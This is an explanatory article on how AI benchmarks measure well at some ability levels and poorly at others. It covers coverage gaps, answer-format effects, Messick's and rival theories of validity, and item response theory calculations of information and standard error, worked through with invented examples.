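# Measurement range: when a benchmark captures an ability well at some levels and poorly at others

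## What does it mean for a benchmark to measure well at some ability levels and badly at others?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The model's score is the share it gets right. Developers use scores to compare models and to see whether a model improves during training. Just as a bathroom scale works for adults but not for a letter or a lorry, a benchmark can measure a middling model well but a very weak or very strong one poorly. Unlike a scale, a benchmark may also begin to measure something different toward the ends of its range.

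Most of the vocabulary for this comes from educational testing. An item is one question or task. A test-taker is the person or AI model that answers it. The construct is the quality the test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, defines a construct as a general attribute that nobody can observe directly, so people try to measure it through items that depend on it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that somebody has to decide what "mathematical ability" means for a given purpose before measuring it.

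GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, is a simple example. According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to answer the word problems, and an answer is marked correct if it exactly matches the reference answer.

Ability is a test-taker's position on the scale of the construct, and difficulty is an item's position on the same scale. Leaving lucky guesses aside, a test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time.

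### A mathematics benchmark and three models

Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 100 problems. Fifty are easy school textbook problems, forty-five are hard school textbook problems, and five come from mathematical olympiads, which are contests for the most gifted school students. The numbers below are invented and show how many answers an automatic scorer marked correct for each of three models.

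| Items | Number | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school problems | 50 | 15 | 48 | 50 |
| Hard school problems | 45 | 3 | 20 | 45 |
| Olympiad problems | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 100 | 18 | 68 | 95 |

The benchmark measures best around the middling model's level. The hard school problems are near that level, so the model solves some and fails others, and a slightly better or worse model would get a different score. In test theory terms, the items carry a lot of information at that level. Away from the middle, three problems arise, and each needs a different fix.

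The strong model solves every school problem and no olympiad problem. Its ability lies in between, perhaps at the level of a regional contest, but the benchmark has no regional-contest problems. This is a coverage gap, a stretch of the difficulty scale with few items or none. If another month of training teaches the model to solve regional-contest problems, its score will stay at 95, and the developers may well conclude that the training didn't help.

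Gaps like this are common in real benchmarks. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 popular benchmarks from the results of a range of models. In AIME24, a set of 30 contest problems that developers often use to follow a model's progress in training, the five widest gaps add up to half of the difficulty scale. AIME24's small size is only part of the explanation, because HumanEval, with 164 programming tasks, has a gap nearly as wide as AIME24's widest.

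Judging by its description, the benchmark covers the top level with five olympiad problems, but all three models fail all five, so these problems don't distinguish between them. The easy school problems are little better at separating the middling model from the strong one, since both pass almost all of them. (Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models pass nearly everything.) There may be nothing wrong with such items, but they don't suit the current models. The olympiad problems could become very useful once a stronger model comes along.

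Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for items of this kind by asking six Qwen3 models each question 20 times and fitting a curve to the success rates from the worst model to the best. On PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the curve was flat for 62% of the items, so those items were no use for telling the six models apart. They include items that all six models pass, items that all six fail, and items on which the better models do worse. The last group is included because the fitted curve can't slope downward, and some of its items may have wrong reference answers or other defects.

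Benchmark makers who aim for harder items can still end up with many that are easy for the models being tested. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined 1,000 MMLU-Pro items on 72 models from after June 2024 and found that a substantial proportion were very easy for them.

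### When the score reflects something else

The weak model's 18 has another cause. It solved 40 of the easy problems, but the scorer marked 25 of those answers wrong because the model wrote them in sentences instead of as bare numbers. Counting them would raise its score to 43. So its score depends heavily on whether it follows the answer format, while the scores of the other two models, which always follow the format, depend on mathematics. When what a benchmark measures changes like this from one ability level to another, the change is called a construct shift. Adding more easy problems would not help, because the model would keep answering them in sentences.

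Format failures of this size do happen. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) ran ten open models on eight English benchmarks and marked the answers in two ways. Under exact match, a response was correct only if it began with the expected answer. Under the second method, another language model judged only whether the response meant the same as the reference answer. Mistral 7B, the weakest of the ten by either method, averaged 0.17 by exact match and 0.63 with the judge.

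Trouble with formatting seems to depend on a model's training at least as much as its ability, so checking only weak models won't find all of it. Bean and colleagues warn that complex instructions lower weaker models' scores disproportionately, but the best model according to the judge, DeepSeek-R1 70B, fell from 0.94 to 0.46 under exact match, which put it second from last. The judge makes mistakes too. It gave several models lower scores than exact match did, which shouldn't happen if it only forgave bad formatting, and Bhowmik and colleagues call it unreliable on one of the benchmarks. But those discrepancies are a few hundredths, compared with a drop of almost half the scale for DeepSeek-R1 70B.

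Newer models have the same problem. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics-olympiad problems, minor fixes to the layout of the answers raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. The original scores had considerably understated both models' ability, but the gap between them barely changed.

Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, reports a more extreme but less clear case. A small Qwen model scored 0 out of 200 on reasoning tasks under automatic marking, and about 85% when a judge model read its replies. Strozzi attributes the gap to the missing answer line. That can't fully explain it, because the automatic rule applied to only 167 of the 200 tasks, and the two scores came from separate runs.

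### Why the average shows none of this

The bottom row of the table doesn't show why a model got its score, because averaging removes the details that would separate the possible explanations. A model that scores 18 may have solved 18 problems, or it may have solved 43 and presented 25 of them badly. If a model's score stays at 95, the model may have stopped improving, or it may be improving where the benchmark has no items. The five missing points could come from problems that are too hard for the model or from problems with wrong reference answers.

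The score also weights each difficulty level by its number of items. A model that solved all five olympiad problems would gain five points, the same as the middling model would gain by solving five more textbook exercises. More generally, as Sun and colleagues describe, if most questions are easy, two models that perform similarly on the easy questions and very differently on the hard ones will get nearly equal scores.

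Results for individual items can reveal such problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from bAbI, an older set of small reasoning tasks. One part is supposed to test basic deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily is afraid of if she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. A statistical analysis grouped items that the same models tend to get right, and the three resulting clusters matched the correct answers: sheep in one, wolf in another, and mouse and cat in the third. So part of the difference between models was their tendency to name a particular animal. An average score can't show this, and evaluators routinely discard the item-level results once they have the average.

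### Valid and reliable for whom?

A benchmark's reliability and validity can vary with the models being tested, though people often treat them as fixed properties. Reliability is how consistent scores stay when the measurement is repeated. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, a chapter in a handbook for the testing profession, write that measurement error typically varies across score levels or test-takers. A single reliability figure for a whole test averages over that variation, and it depends on who took the test. The invented benchmark would look very reliable in a group containing the weak, the middling and the strong model, but almost completely unreliable in a group of five strong models.

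A consistent score can be mistaken for a precise measurement of ability. The strong model will score about 95 again on a fresh set of 100 problems built to the same plan, because it is nearly certain to solve or nearly certain to fail almost every one of them. Its ability could still be anywhere between the levels needed for school and olympiad problems.

Validity concerns whether the evidence supports what people take a score to mean. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose theory underlies the modern view, named two threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct it is meant to measure, or its scores may depend on something outside that construct. Either threat can be serious at one ability level and absent at another. In the example, reading the score as mathematical ability is reasonable for the middling model and wrong for the weak one. Repeating the test won't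 expose the mistake, since a model that always answers in sentences will lose the same points every time. Similarly, Lee and Harris write that verbal skill threatens validity if it affects people's scores on a test of mathematical computation, but that it rarely plays any role in estimates of reliability.

For a given use, a benchmark's measurement range is the span of ability levels over which its scores are precise enough and measure what people claim they measure. The same benchmark can have a much wider range for one use than for another.

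Measurement errors affect ranking less than any other use of a benchmark when the models are far apart in ability. The invented benchmark still ranks its three models correctly, because the weak model would come last even with its 25 points restored, but it could not rank five strong models.

Tracking a model during training is more demanding because it requires informative items at every ability level the model will pass through. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement stays within a range of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's widest gap, then in the worst case no number of repeated evaluations can detect it.

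Checking whether a model has reached a threshold requires precision only at that threshold. If a school wants to know whether a model has mastered hard textbook problems before using it as a tutor, the forty-five hard items work well, and the poor measurement at the bottom of the scale doesn't matter. Five items are very weak evidence of whether a model has reached olympiad level, and a score of zero on them doesn't show how far below that level the model is.

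### How seldom benchmark makers ask

The best evidence on current practice is the review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keywords and screening by an AI model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed these by hand, kept 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

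Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Close to three in five benchmarks therefore lacked an agreed definition. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. Agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It did not count how many benchmark makers check precision at each ability level, but that number can hardly be large, because a paper with no uncertainty estimate cannot report how uncertainty differs between weak and strong models.

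## What does Messick's theory of validity say about different levels of performance?

Testing specialists traditionally divided validity into three types. A test had content validity if its items covered the subject, criterion validity if its scores predicted something that mattered, such as later grades, and construct validity if its scores reflected the quality its makers wanted to measure. In his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick called this division fragmented and incomplete. He replaced it with a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions people base on scores.

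Messick treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself, because a score depends on who answers the items and in what circumstances as well as on the items. For example, the weak model scored 18 on the invented mathematics benchmark but could solve more than 18 of the problems. We can validly interpret its score as the number of correct answers it gave in the required form, but not as the number of problems it could solve. Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015) criticizes other parts of the theory but lists this view of validity among the points on which theorists widely agree.

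Nearly all of Messick's examples concern people. But he uses "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour and allows that scores may also describe objects and institutions, so his definition needs little extension to cover AI models.

### Too narrow and too broad

Messick named two threats to validity, construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. The first occurs when a test is too narrow, and the second when it is so broad that something outside the construct affects the scores. He uses "variance" to mean differences that recur on retesting, not random error. He thought both threats were present in every test.

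Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes a task harder for some people for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that requires too much reading, so that poor readers and people with limited English get scores below their real knowledge. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, which can happen when a question's format reveals the answer or the material is already familiar. Some readers may know the passage in a comprehension test, and a musician may have practiced the piece set for a sight-reading exercise. A language model trained on a benchmark's questions has much the same advantage.

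Whether the weak model's 25 lost answers count as irrelevant difficulty depends on how one defines the construct, which Messick calls a "tricky and contentious issue". He notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. But the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics counted both knowledge and communication as parts of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Messick also grants that if the only aim is to predict performance in a job that requires reading, reading skill belongs in the score.

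A developer could defend the benchmark in the same way. If another program will read the model's answers and can handle only bare numbers, a model that writes sentences is worse at the job. But the developer must then read every model's score as a combined measure of solving problems and following the format. The developer can't fairly call the strong model's 95 mathematical ability and the weak model's 18 something else.

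### What should make the harder tasks harder

Messick came closest to the question of levels when he wrote about performance standards. These are the achievement levels, such as "basic" and "proficient", that education authorities define for school subjects. In *Standards-Based Score Interpretation*, Messick (1994) held that such standards should reflect "increasing levels of construct complexity" and not irrelevant difficulty, and that they should describe the knowledge and skills used at each level.

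A problem that asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 can be made harder in at least two ways. One is to ask instead for a proof that no right-angled triangle with whole-number sides has an area that is a perfect square. Another is to keep the triangle but give its sides in rods, cubits and fathoms, within a page of legal prose. Fewer test-takers will succeed at either version than at the original, but only the proof demands more mathematics, unless the construct includes working with old units.

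The two revised items could even have the same success rate, and then their difficulty estimates would be equal. So those estimates can't show whether a benchmark's upper levels contain more mathematics or just more obstacles. This matters for anyone building a harder successor to an old benchmark, because the obvious check is whether models now score lower, and either kind of difficulty lowers scores, as do mistaken reference answers.

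Messick's remedy was to begin with domain theory, his term for research into what people do when they perform well in a field and what makes its tasks hard. Test makers would then choose tasks whose difficulty comes from those sources. He added that tasks chosen to reflect what distinguishes experts would usually differ from tasks chosen to reflect what people in the field ordinarily do. In his 1994 report, he also wanted content standards to cover the subject and match the students' stage of developing expertise. In mathematics, for example, the right content for beginners may therefore be wrong for experts.

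Messick wanted evidence that test-takers use the processes an item is supposed to call for, not just expert opinion that it looks like a reasoning problem. To gather this evidence, researchers can ask people to think aloud, record their eye movements, time each part of a task, look at which parts of a test correlate, or build a computer model of how someone would solve the task.

Some of these methods carry over to AI models better than others. Eye tracking can't be used, because models have no eye movements. A model's written reasoning is the closest equivalent to thinking aloud, though it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Correlations between items can be used directly. They revealed a flaw in bAbI's deduction questions, on which models differed partly in their tendency to name a particular animal.

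Process evidence is especially relevant to different levels of performance because people at different levels may answer the same item in different ways. A child may work out 7 × 8 by repeated addition, while an adult remembers it. A correct answer is then evidence of calculation in the child and of memory in the adult. Messick proposed comparing the strategies of novices and experts to find out what a problem-solving test measures.

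### From groups of people to levels of ability

Measurement range is not Messick's term. His best-known definition of validity, from a 1989 handbook chapter also titled "Validity", makes no mention of levels either. It speaks of an "integrated evaluative judgment" about inferences and actions based on scores. The case for judging a benchmark's validity level by level therefore takes several steps, and only some of them are his:

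1. Validity belongs to what people take a score to mean. This is Messick's own position.
2. Nobody may simply assume that the meaning stays the same across different people or groups. This is also his. He calls it "a persistent and perennial empirical question".
3. Test-takers at one level of ability count as a group in this sense. Here the argument applies Messick to a new case, though his comparison of novices and experts comes close.
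4. Each of the two threats can be serious at one level and minor at another. Messick says that irrelevant difficulty affects some individuals or groups and not others. Extending this to ability levels, and to underrepresentation, is an application of his view.
5. Evidence that scores reflect mathematical ability in middling models therefore doesn't show that they do so in weak or strong ones. Messick did not draw this conclusion in these terms.

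Treating ability levels as groups is the step most open to objection. A researcher can find out who has limited English without looking at their science scores, but evaluators usually sort models by ability using the very scores whose meaning is in doubt. On the invented benchmark, they would group the weak model, which solved 43 problems, with models that really solved only 18. Any comparison between levels would then start from badly sorted groups. This is more a practical problem than a flaw in the principle. Evaluators can sort the models by a different benchmark or mark the answers again by another method, but they need some evidence from outside the original scores.

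This step also has a precedent in the work of the psychometrician John Michael Linacre, who compared how difficult the same items were for a high-performing and a low-performing group. Two items were equally hard for the high group but lay almost at the extremes of the scale for the low group. He thought they probably had flaws or other features that made them "essentially different items for the two performance groups". Linacre treated this as a problem of construct validity and cited Messick's 1989 chapter. To decide which group's ordering to trust, he suggested predicting the order of the items from a theory of the construct, then checking which group matches it better.

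Messick did not ask for proof at every score. He described evidence about generalizability, which shows whether scores keep their meaning across tasks, settings and groups, as a way of setting the boundaries of that meaning. An evaluator can likewise look for the places where something is likely to change, such as the point below which models stop following the answer format. This could justify asking for separate evidence for scores of 18 and 68 but not for 67 and 68, where there may be no reason to expect a change.

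The theory is less helpful with the strong model, whose score stayed at 95 while it learned to solve regional-contest problems. Messick used "underrepresentation" to mean that a test leaves out part of the construct, so a lack of harder problems doesn't necessarily count. A benchmark without contest problems is too narrow in his sense if those problems require something that school problems don't, such as constructing a proof. If they are only longer versions of school exercises, the benchmark is less precise at that level but doesn't leave out any kind of mathematics. Messick discussed measurement error under the heading of generalizability, but his account of validity has no method for calculating the size of the error at a given level of ability.

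### What his rivals would make of a test that works only in the middle

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) disagree that validity belongs to interpretations. In *The Concept of Validity*, they propose a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Validity then depends on how the test works, regardless of what anyone concludes from the scores.

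How this applies to a limited test depends on the range of variation being considered. Suppose a digital thermometer displays 50 degrees for anything hotter than 50. Temperature causes its readings to vary across most of the weather on Earth, so it seems unreasonable to deny that it measures temperature. But it is useless for comparing two ovens, because the difference in their temperatures doesn't affect the display. The definition doesn't settle whether to call this a valid thermometer with a limited range or one that is invalid above 50. If we apply the definition to each part of the range separately, the result for the strong model is clear. Learning to solve regional-contest problems raised the model's ability but left its score unchanged, so the causal condition fails in that part of the range.

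It is less clear whether the benchmark is valid for weak models. Their scores depend heavily on format, but mathematical ability still has some effect, since a model that can't solve any of the problems will score close to zero. If any causal effect is enough for validity, the benchmark is still valid for these models, which seems too generous. Messick treats validity as a judgement of degree, which better suits a score that depends more on following instructions than on mathematical ability.

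The causal definition does guard against a mistake that is easy to make with AI models. Suppose that further training improves both a model's mathematics and its habit of answering with only a number, as the benchmark requires. Among weak models, scores will rise along with mathematical ability even if the whole rise comes from better formatting. A researcher who looked only at this correlation could wrongly take it as evidence that the benchmark measures these models' mathematical ability. To test whether formatting affects the scores, the researcher could change the format instructions, keep the problems the same, and see how much the scores change.

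Borsboom and colleagues contrast their emphasis on causes with a prevailing focus on meaning and correlation. This is a little unfair to Messick, who ranked responses to experimental treatments among the more illuminating kinds of evidence. Researchers following either theory would often run the same experiment but use different terms for the result.

Another complaint about validity theory is that it leaves researchers unsure what to do first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the professional standards of the time described how to collect many kinds of evidence but gave little guidance on which kinds to choose, which encouraged people to choose whatever was easiest to collect. He suggested writing out every inference and assumption that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision, which he called the interpretive argument. Researchers then test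 its plausibility, starting with the most doubtful parts, and their case for believing it is the validity argument.

An interpretive argument for the invented benchmark might have four steps. The marks show which problems the model solved, and those problems show how it would do on a fresh set built to the same plan. That expected score shows its mathematical ability, which shows whether it is good enough to tutor schoolchildren. The first three steps are fairly plausible for the middling model. For the weak model, the first step fails because the marks don't show which problems it solved. For the strong model, the argument first fails at the third step, from expected score to ability.

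The two failures need different evidence, so an evaluator should re-mark the weak model's answers and give the strong model harder problems. An evaluator who wants to use the benchmark only for middling models can state that limit in the argument and defend a narrower claim.

The method works only if someone thinks to write down the relevant assumption. Messick made this point about an example Kane published in 1992, a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus. None of the seven assumptions Kane examined dealt explicitly with the use of a total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Messick wondered whether separate minimum scores for each skill would place students better. A benchmark average likewise lets strength at one level of difficulty make up for weakness at another, and few people would think to list "a point means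 the same at every level" among their assumptions. Messick's theory partly guards against this omission, because its checklist of six aspects of validity includes whether the scoring fits the structure of the construct.

Cizek objects to Messick's definition of validity itself, which combines the meaning of scores and the justification for using them in one judgement. Cizek argues that the two can't be combined and that nobody has ever produced such a judgement. For Cizek, evidence about what scores mean is necessary to justify a use but never sufficient. A biology examination may be an excellent measure of what students know about biology, but that doesn't settle whether schools should withhold diplomas from students who fail it. Nor would a rise in the number of students who stay in school show that the examination matched the curriculum.

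He illustrates the point with an experiment described by the psychologist Robert Guion in 1980, in which men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line. When the line was very close, the women packed faster because their arms were shorter on average and the men were too cramped to move quickly. The result accurately described golf ball packing under those conditions, but it was wrong as a measure of packing speed in general because arm length affected it. The men's higher failure rate revealed the problem, and Cizek accepts that the results of using a test can occasionally expose a mistake about its construct in this way.

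Measurement range depends on both what scores mean and whether they suit a particular use, which Cizek wants to keep separate. What scores mean at a given level and how much error they contain are the same for every user, but whether that much error is tolerable depends on the use. Two developers could agree completely about how a benchmark behaves at every level and still give it different ranges because they plan to use it differently.

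Evaluators could not choose what the scores mean. If weak models' scores mostly reflect formatting, those scores are unsuitable for any purpose that requires a measure of the models' mathematical ability. The benchmark can still support the claim that the weak model is worse than the middling one. That interpretation is more modest and has its own evidence. Cizek would have evaluators repeat the whole exercise for each interpretation and each use they intend.

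## How is a test's precision at each ability level calculated?

Item response theory relates a test-taker's ability to the chance of success on each item. Many large testing programmes use it to build and score their tests. It can also be used to calculate a test's precision at every level of ability.

Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, states the theory's main assumption that the chance of answering an item correctly depends on only one characteristic of the test-taker, their ability. Livingston acknowledges that many real tests don't quite meet this assumption. For example, a history test may have some items on government and others on the arts, and a person can be better at one than the other. The theory can still work well if the test comes close enough to meeting the assumption.

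Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) share a scale with no natural zero, so statisticians often set zero at the average ability of some group of test-takers. A model at θ = 2 is then well above that group's average.

### From an item's curve to its information

Researchers often apply the two-parameter model to AI benchmarks. It gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and the chance of success P is

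P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half. For an item with a = 1, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one who is two units above succeeds 88% of the time. At the same distances below, the figures are 27% and 12%. Plotting P against ability gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the item's own difficulty. A larger a makes it steeper.

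An item is most useful for test-takers near its own difficulty because its curve is steepest there. For an item with b = 0 and a = 1, a model at θ = −0.5 succeeds 38% of the time and a model at θ = 0.5 succeeds 62% of the time, a difference of 24 percentage points. Models at θ = 3.5 and θ = 4.5 are also one unit apart, but their success rates are 97% and 99%. Similarly, if a chess grandmaster and a good club player each play a beginner, both will almost certainly win, so the results won't show which of them is better.

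Luck matters too. A model with a 50% chance of success is as unpredictable as a coin toss, while one with a 99% chance nearly always gives the same result. Information compares the steepness of the curve with the amount of luck:

information = (slope of the curve)² / (P(1 − P))

The bottom of the fraction is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Far from the item's difficulty, luck shrinks, but the squared slope shrinks faster, so information falls. In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P), and the formula simplifies to

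information = a²P(1 − P)

With a = 1, an item's information is 0.25 at the item's own difficulty, 0.105 two units away and 0.018 four units away. Doubling the discrimination to a = 2 quadruples the information at the item's difficulty to 1, but lowers it to 0.07 two units away. A highly discriminating item therefore separates test-takers very well within a narrow range of ability and is nearly useless outside that range.

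In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) give an example from ProofGrid, their benchmark of proofs in formal logic. One proof-writing item has a difficulty of 1.19 and a discrimination of 1.53. Its information is 0.58 for a model at θ = 1.2, roughly the ability of Gemini 3, and less than 0.08 for a model at θ = −1, roughly the ability of Grok-3.

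### A test of 100 items

A test's information at any ability level is the sum of its items' information at that level. The standard error, the typical size of the error in an ability estimate, is one divided by the square root of that sum. About two thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true ability.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, all with a = 1. Sixty are easy (b = −1), thirty are harder (b = 0) and ten are harder still (b = 1). For a model at θ = −1, the sixty easy items are at its level and contribute 60 × 0.25 = 15. The thirty items one unit away contribute 30 × 0.197 = 5.9, and the ten items two units away contribute 10 × 0.105 = 1.05. The total is about 22, so the standard error is 1/√22, or 0.21. The expected score is the sum of the model's chances of success on all 100 items. The table repeats these calculations from θ = −4 to θ = 4.

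| Ability θ | Expected score | Information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| −3 | 9 | 7.8 | 0.36 |
| −2 | 20 | 15.4 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 39 | 21.9 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 62 | 21.3 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 80 | 14.7 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 91 | 7.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 96 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 99 | 1.4 | 0.85 |

If a model improves from θ = −1 to θ = 0, its expected score rises from 39 to 62, but an equal improvement from θ = 3 to θ = 4 raises it only from 96 to 99.

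The second improvement is harder to detect because the standard errors are larger. The standard error of a difference between two estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For models at −1 and 0, this is 0.30, less than a third of the true gap of one unit. For models at 3 and 4, it is 1.0, as large as the gap.

Precision is worst where scores are steadiest, because the score there also changes little with ability. At θ = 3, luck typically moves the score by 1.9 points, compared with 4.7 points at θ = −1, but the expected score rises by only 3.5 points per unit of ability, compared with 22 at θ = −1. Dividing the effect of luck by the effect of ability gives the standard errors in the table, which are 1.9/3.5 = 0.54 at θ = 3 and 4.7/22 = 0.21 at θ = −1. Going from 50 correct answers to 51 raises the ability estimate by about 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises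 it by about 0.7.

Very close to the ceiling, even the standard error is only a rough guide. A model at θ = 4 has a 24% chance of answering all 100 items correctly. Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* explains that the usual method of estimating ability gives positive infinity for a perfect score, because a perfect score always becomes more likely as ability rises. A perfect score therefore puts a rough lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. Similarly, the estimate for a score of zero is negative infinity.

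Making the test longer with the same mix of items adds little precision at high ability levels. The benchmark would need about 1,600 items to measure a model at θ = 4 as precisely as it now measures one at θ = −1. Adding 83 items with b = 4 would give the same precision.

The items' difficulties matter so much because each item provides a limited amount of information. Its total information over the whole ability scale equals its discrimination, whatever its difficulty. The 100 items here have a total of 100, which a developer can concentrate around one level or spread out. Spacing their difficulties evenly from −4 to 4 would raise the standard error in the middle of the scale to about 0.29 but reduce it at θ = 4 from 0.85 to 0.40. Baker notes that a general-purpose test would ideally be equally precise at every ability level, but that this is hard to achieve.

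Two tests of the same ability can therefore suit people at different ability levels. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) placed two short tests of reflective reasoning on one scale. The older test was most informative at about one standard deviation below average ability. The newer test was most informative at about one standard deviation above average, and it was more informative than the older test only at that level and above.

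These curves are themselves estimates. In the same study, the estimated discrimination of one item on the older test changed widely when the researchers resampled the participants. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the estimates of the whole test's information became uncertain too. (With only a few AI models to estimate from, this problem can be worse.)

AI benchmarks also differ in the ability levels at which they are informative. An information value such as 22 has no meaning outside its own scale, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou convert information into a score between 0 and 1. They average a task's information over a range of ability, then divide by the highest average the task could reach if every item kept its discrimination but had a difficulty in the middle of that range. One of their proof-checking tasks scored 0.93 for abilities between −0.7 and 0.7, but only 0.21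 between −1.9 and −0.6. A family of difficult proof-writing problems scored 0.845 among the strongest models but was useless for telling weaker models apart.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total and found that many of the items contributed little information about a given model. A benchmark's information curve is therefore most useful when shown with the abilities of the models that take it. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) shows both by shading the ability range that contains the middle 90% of the models, so readers can see whether the curve peaks near that range.

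### What lucky guesses and careless mistakes cost

In the two-parameter model, a sufficiently weak test-taker has almost no chance of success. That is wrong for a multiple-choice item with four options, which a test-taker who knows nothing can still answer correctly about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter, c, which is the success rate of someone with extremely low ability:

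P = c + (1 − c)F

Here F is the two-parameter curve. On one reading of the formula, a test-taker knows the answer with probability F and otherwise guesses, with probability c of being right.

Guessing lowers an item's information at every ability level. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, prove a convenient formula for the loss. They study examinations in which people may use an AI assistant, so a candidate who can't do a task may simply submit the assistant's answer, which works mathematically like a guess. The item's information becomes

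information = a²F(1 − F) × (1 − c/P)

The last factor is the share of its information that the item keeps. If c = 0.25, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the item keeps 1 − 0.25/0.625, or 60%, of its information. With a = 1, it keeps about 26% when the test-taker's ability is two units below the item's difficulty and about 73% when it is two units above.

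The loss is largest for weak test-takers because most of their correct answers are guesses. Two units below the item's difficulty, a test-taker succeeds 34% of the time but knows the answer only 12% of the time. Strong test-takers know nearly all the answers they get right, but the main evidence for separating them is their failures. Guessing turns a quarter of what would otherwise be failures into successes, so even at very high ability an item keeps no more than 75% of its information.

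If all 100 items in the example had a 25% guessing rate, the benchmark would lose more precision for the weak model than for the strong one. Without guessing, its information is 7.8 at both θ = −3 and θ = 2. With guessing, it falls to 1.8 at θ = −3 and 5.6 at θ = 2. The standard error doubles for the weak model, from 0.36 to 0.74, but rises only to 0.42 for the strong model.

A developer can compensate for guessing by adding items. Peh and colleagues show that equal precision at the items' difficulty requires (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as many items, or 1.67 times as many if c = 0.25. Guessing also moves each item's most informative point upwards. This point is 0.31 units above the item's difficulty when a = 1 and c = 0.25, according to a formula in Tan (2024), *Evaluating assessment via item response theory utilizing information function with R*.

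Peh and colleagues note that c is often lower in practice than one divided by the number of options, so evaluators shouldn't assume the two are always equal. For this reason, some psychometricians call c a pseudo-chance level.

Strong test-takers can have the opposite problem. The upper asymptote, d, is the highest success rate that even unlimited ability gives on an item. Tan calls it the inattention parameter because people sometimes fail easy items when their attention lapses. An AI model may likewise make a slip in a long calculation or give a correct answer that the scorer can't read. An item with a wrong key is an extreme case, because a model that solves the problem gets no credit. Including both parameters gives the four-parameter model:

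P = c + (d − c)F

In *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model*, Magis (2013) credits this version to Barton and Lord (1981). Without guessing, an item keeps 1 − (1 − d)/(1 − P) of the information it would have if d were 1. Suppose that a = 1 and d = 0.95, so that test-takers fail 5% of the items they know how to solve. The item keeps 90% of its information at its own difficulty, 69% two units above and 25% four units above. Four units above, almost three quarters of failures are slips, which are poor evidence of what the test-taker can do.

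On the 100-item benchmark, a 5% slip rate would raise the standard error from 0.21 to 0.22 for a model at θ = −1, and from 0.85 to 1.59 for a model at θ = 4. A small rate of errors in the answer format or the marking can therefore make comparisons between strong models unreliable while barely affecting middling ones.

### Why one reliability figure isn't enough

Before item response theory, psychometricians mostly used classical test theory, and its reliability coefficient is still common. The theory treats each score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from differences in true scores, so it runs from 0 to 1.

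Without guesses or slips, the 100-item benchmark has a reliability of 0.85 in a group with half its models at θ = −1 and half at θ = 0. Its reliability is 0.35 in a group split between θ = 3 and θ = 4, even though the models differ in ability by the same amount.

If half the models are at θ = −1 and half at θ = 4, the reliability is 0.99, because the distance between the two halves is much larger than the error. Yet the standard error for the stronger half is four times that for the weaker half.

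*Test and item information functions in dexter* (Dexterities, 2018) cites a 1996 paper by Susan Embretson for the main difference between classical test theory and item response theory. In classical test theory, one standard error applies to every score in a particular population. In item response theory, the standard error varies with the score but carries over to other populations. For example, adding a hundred weak models to a leaderboard can change the benchmark's reliability coefficient, but it doesn't change how precisely the items measure a model at θ = 4.

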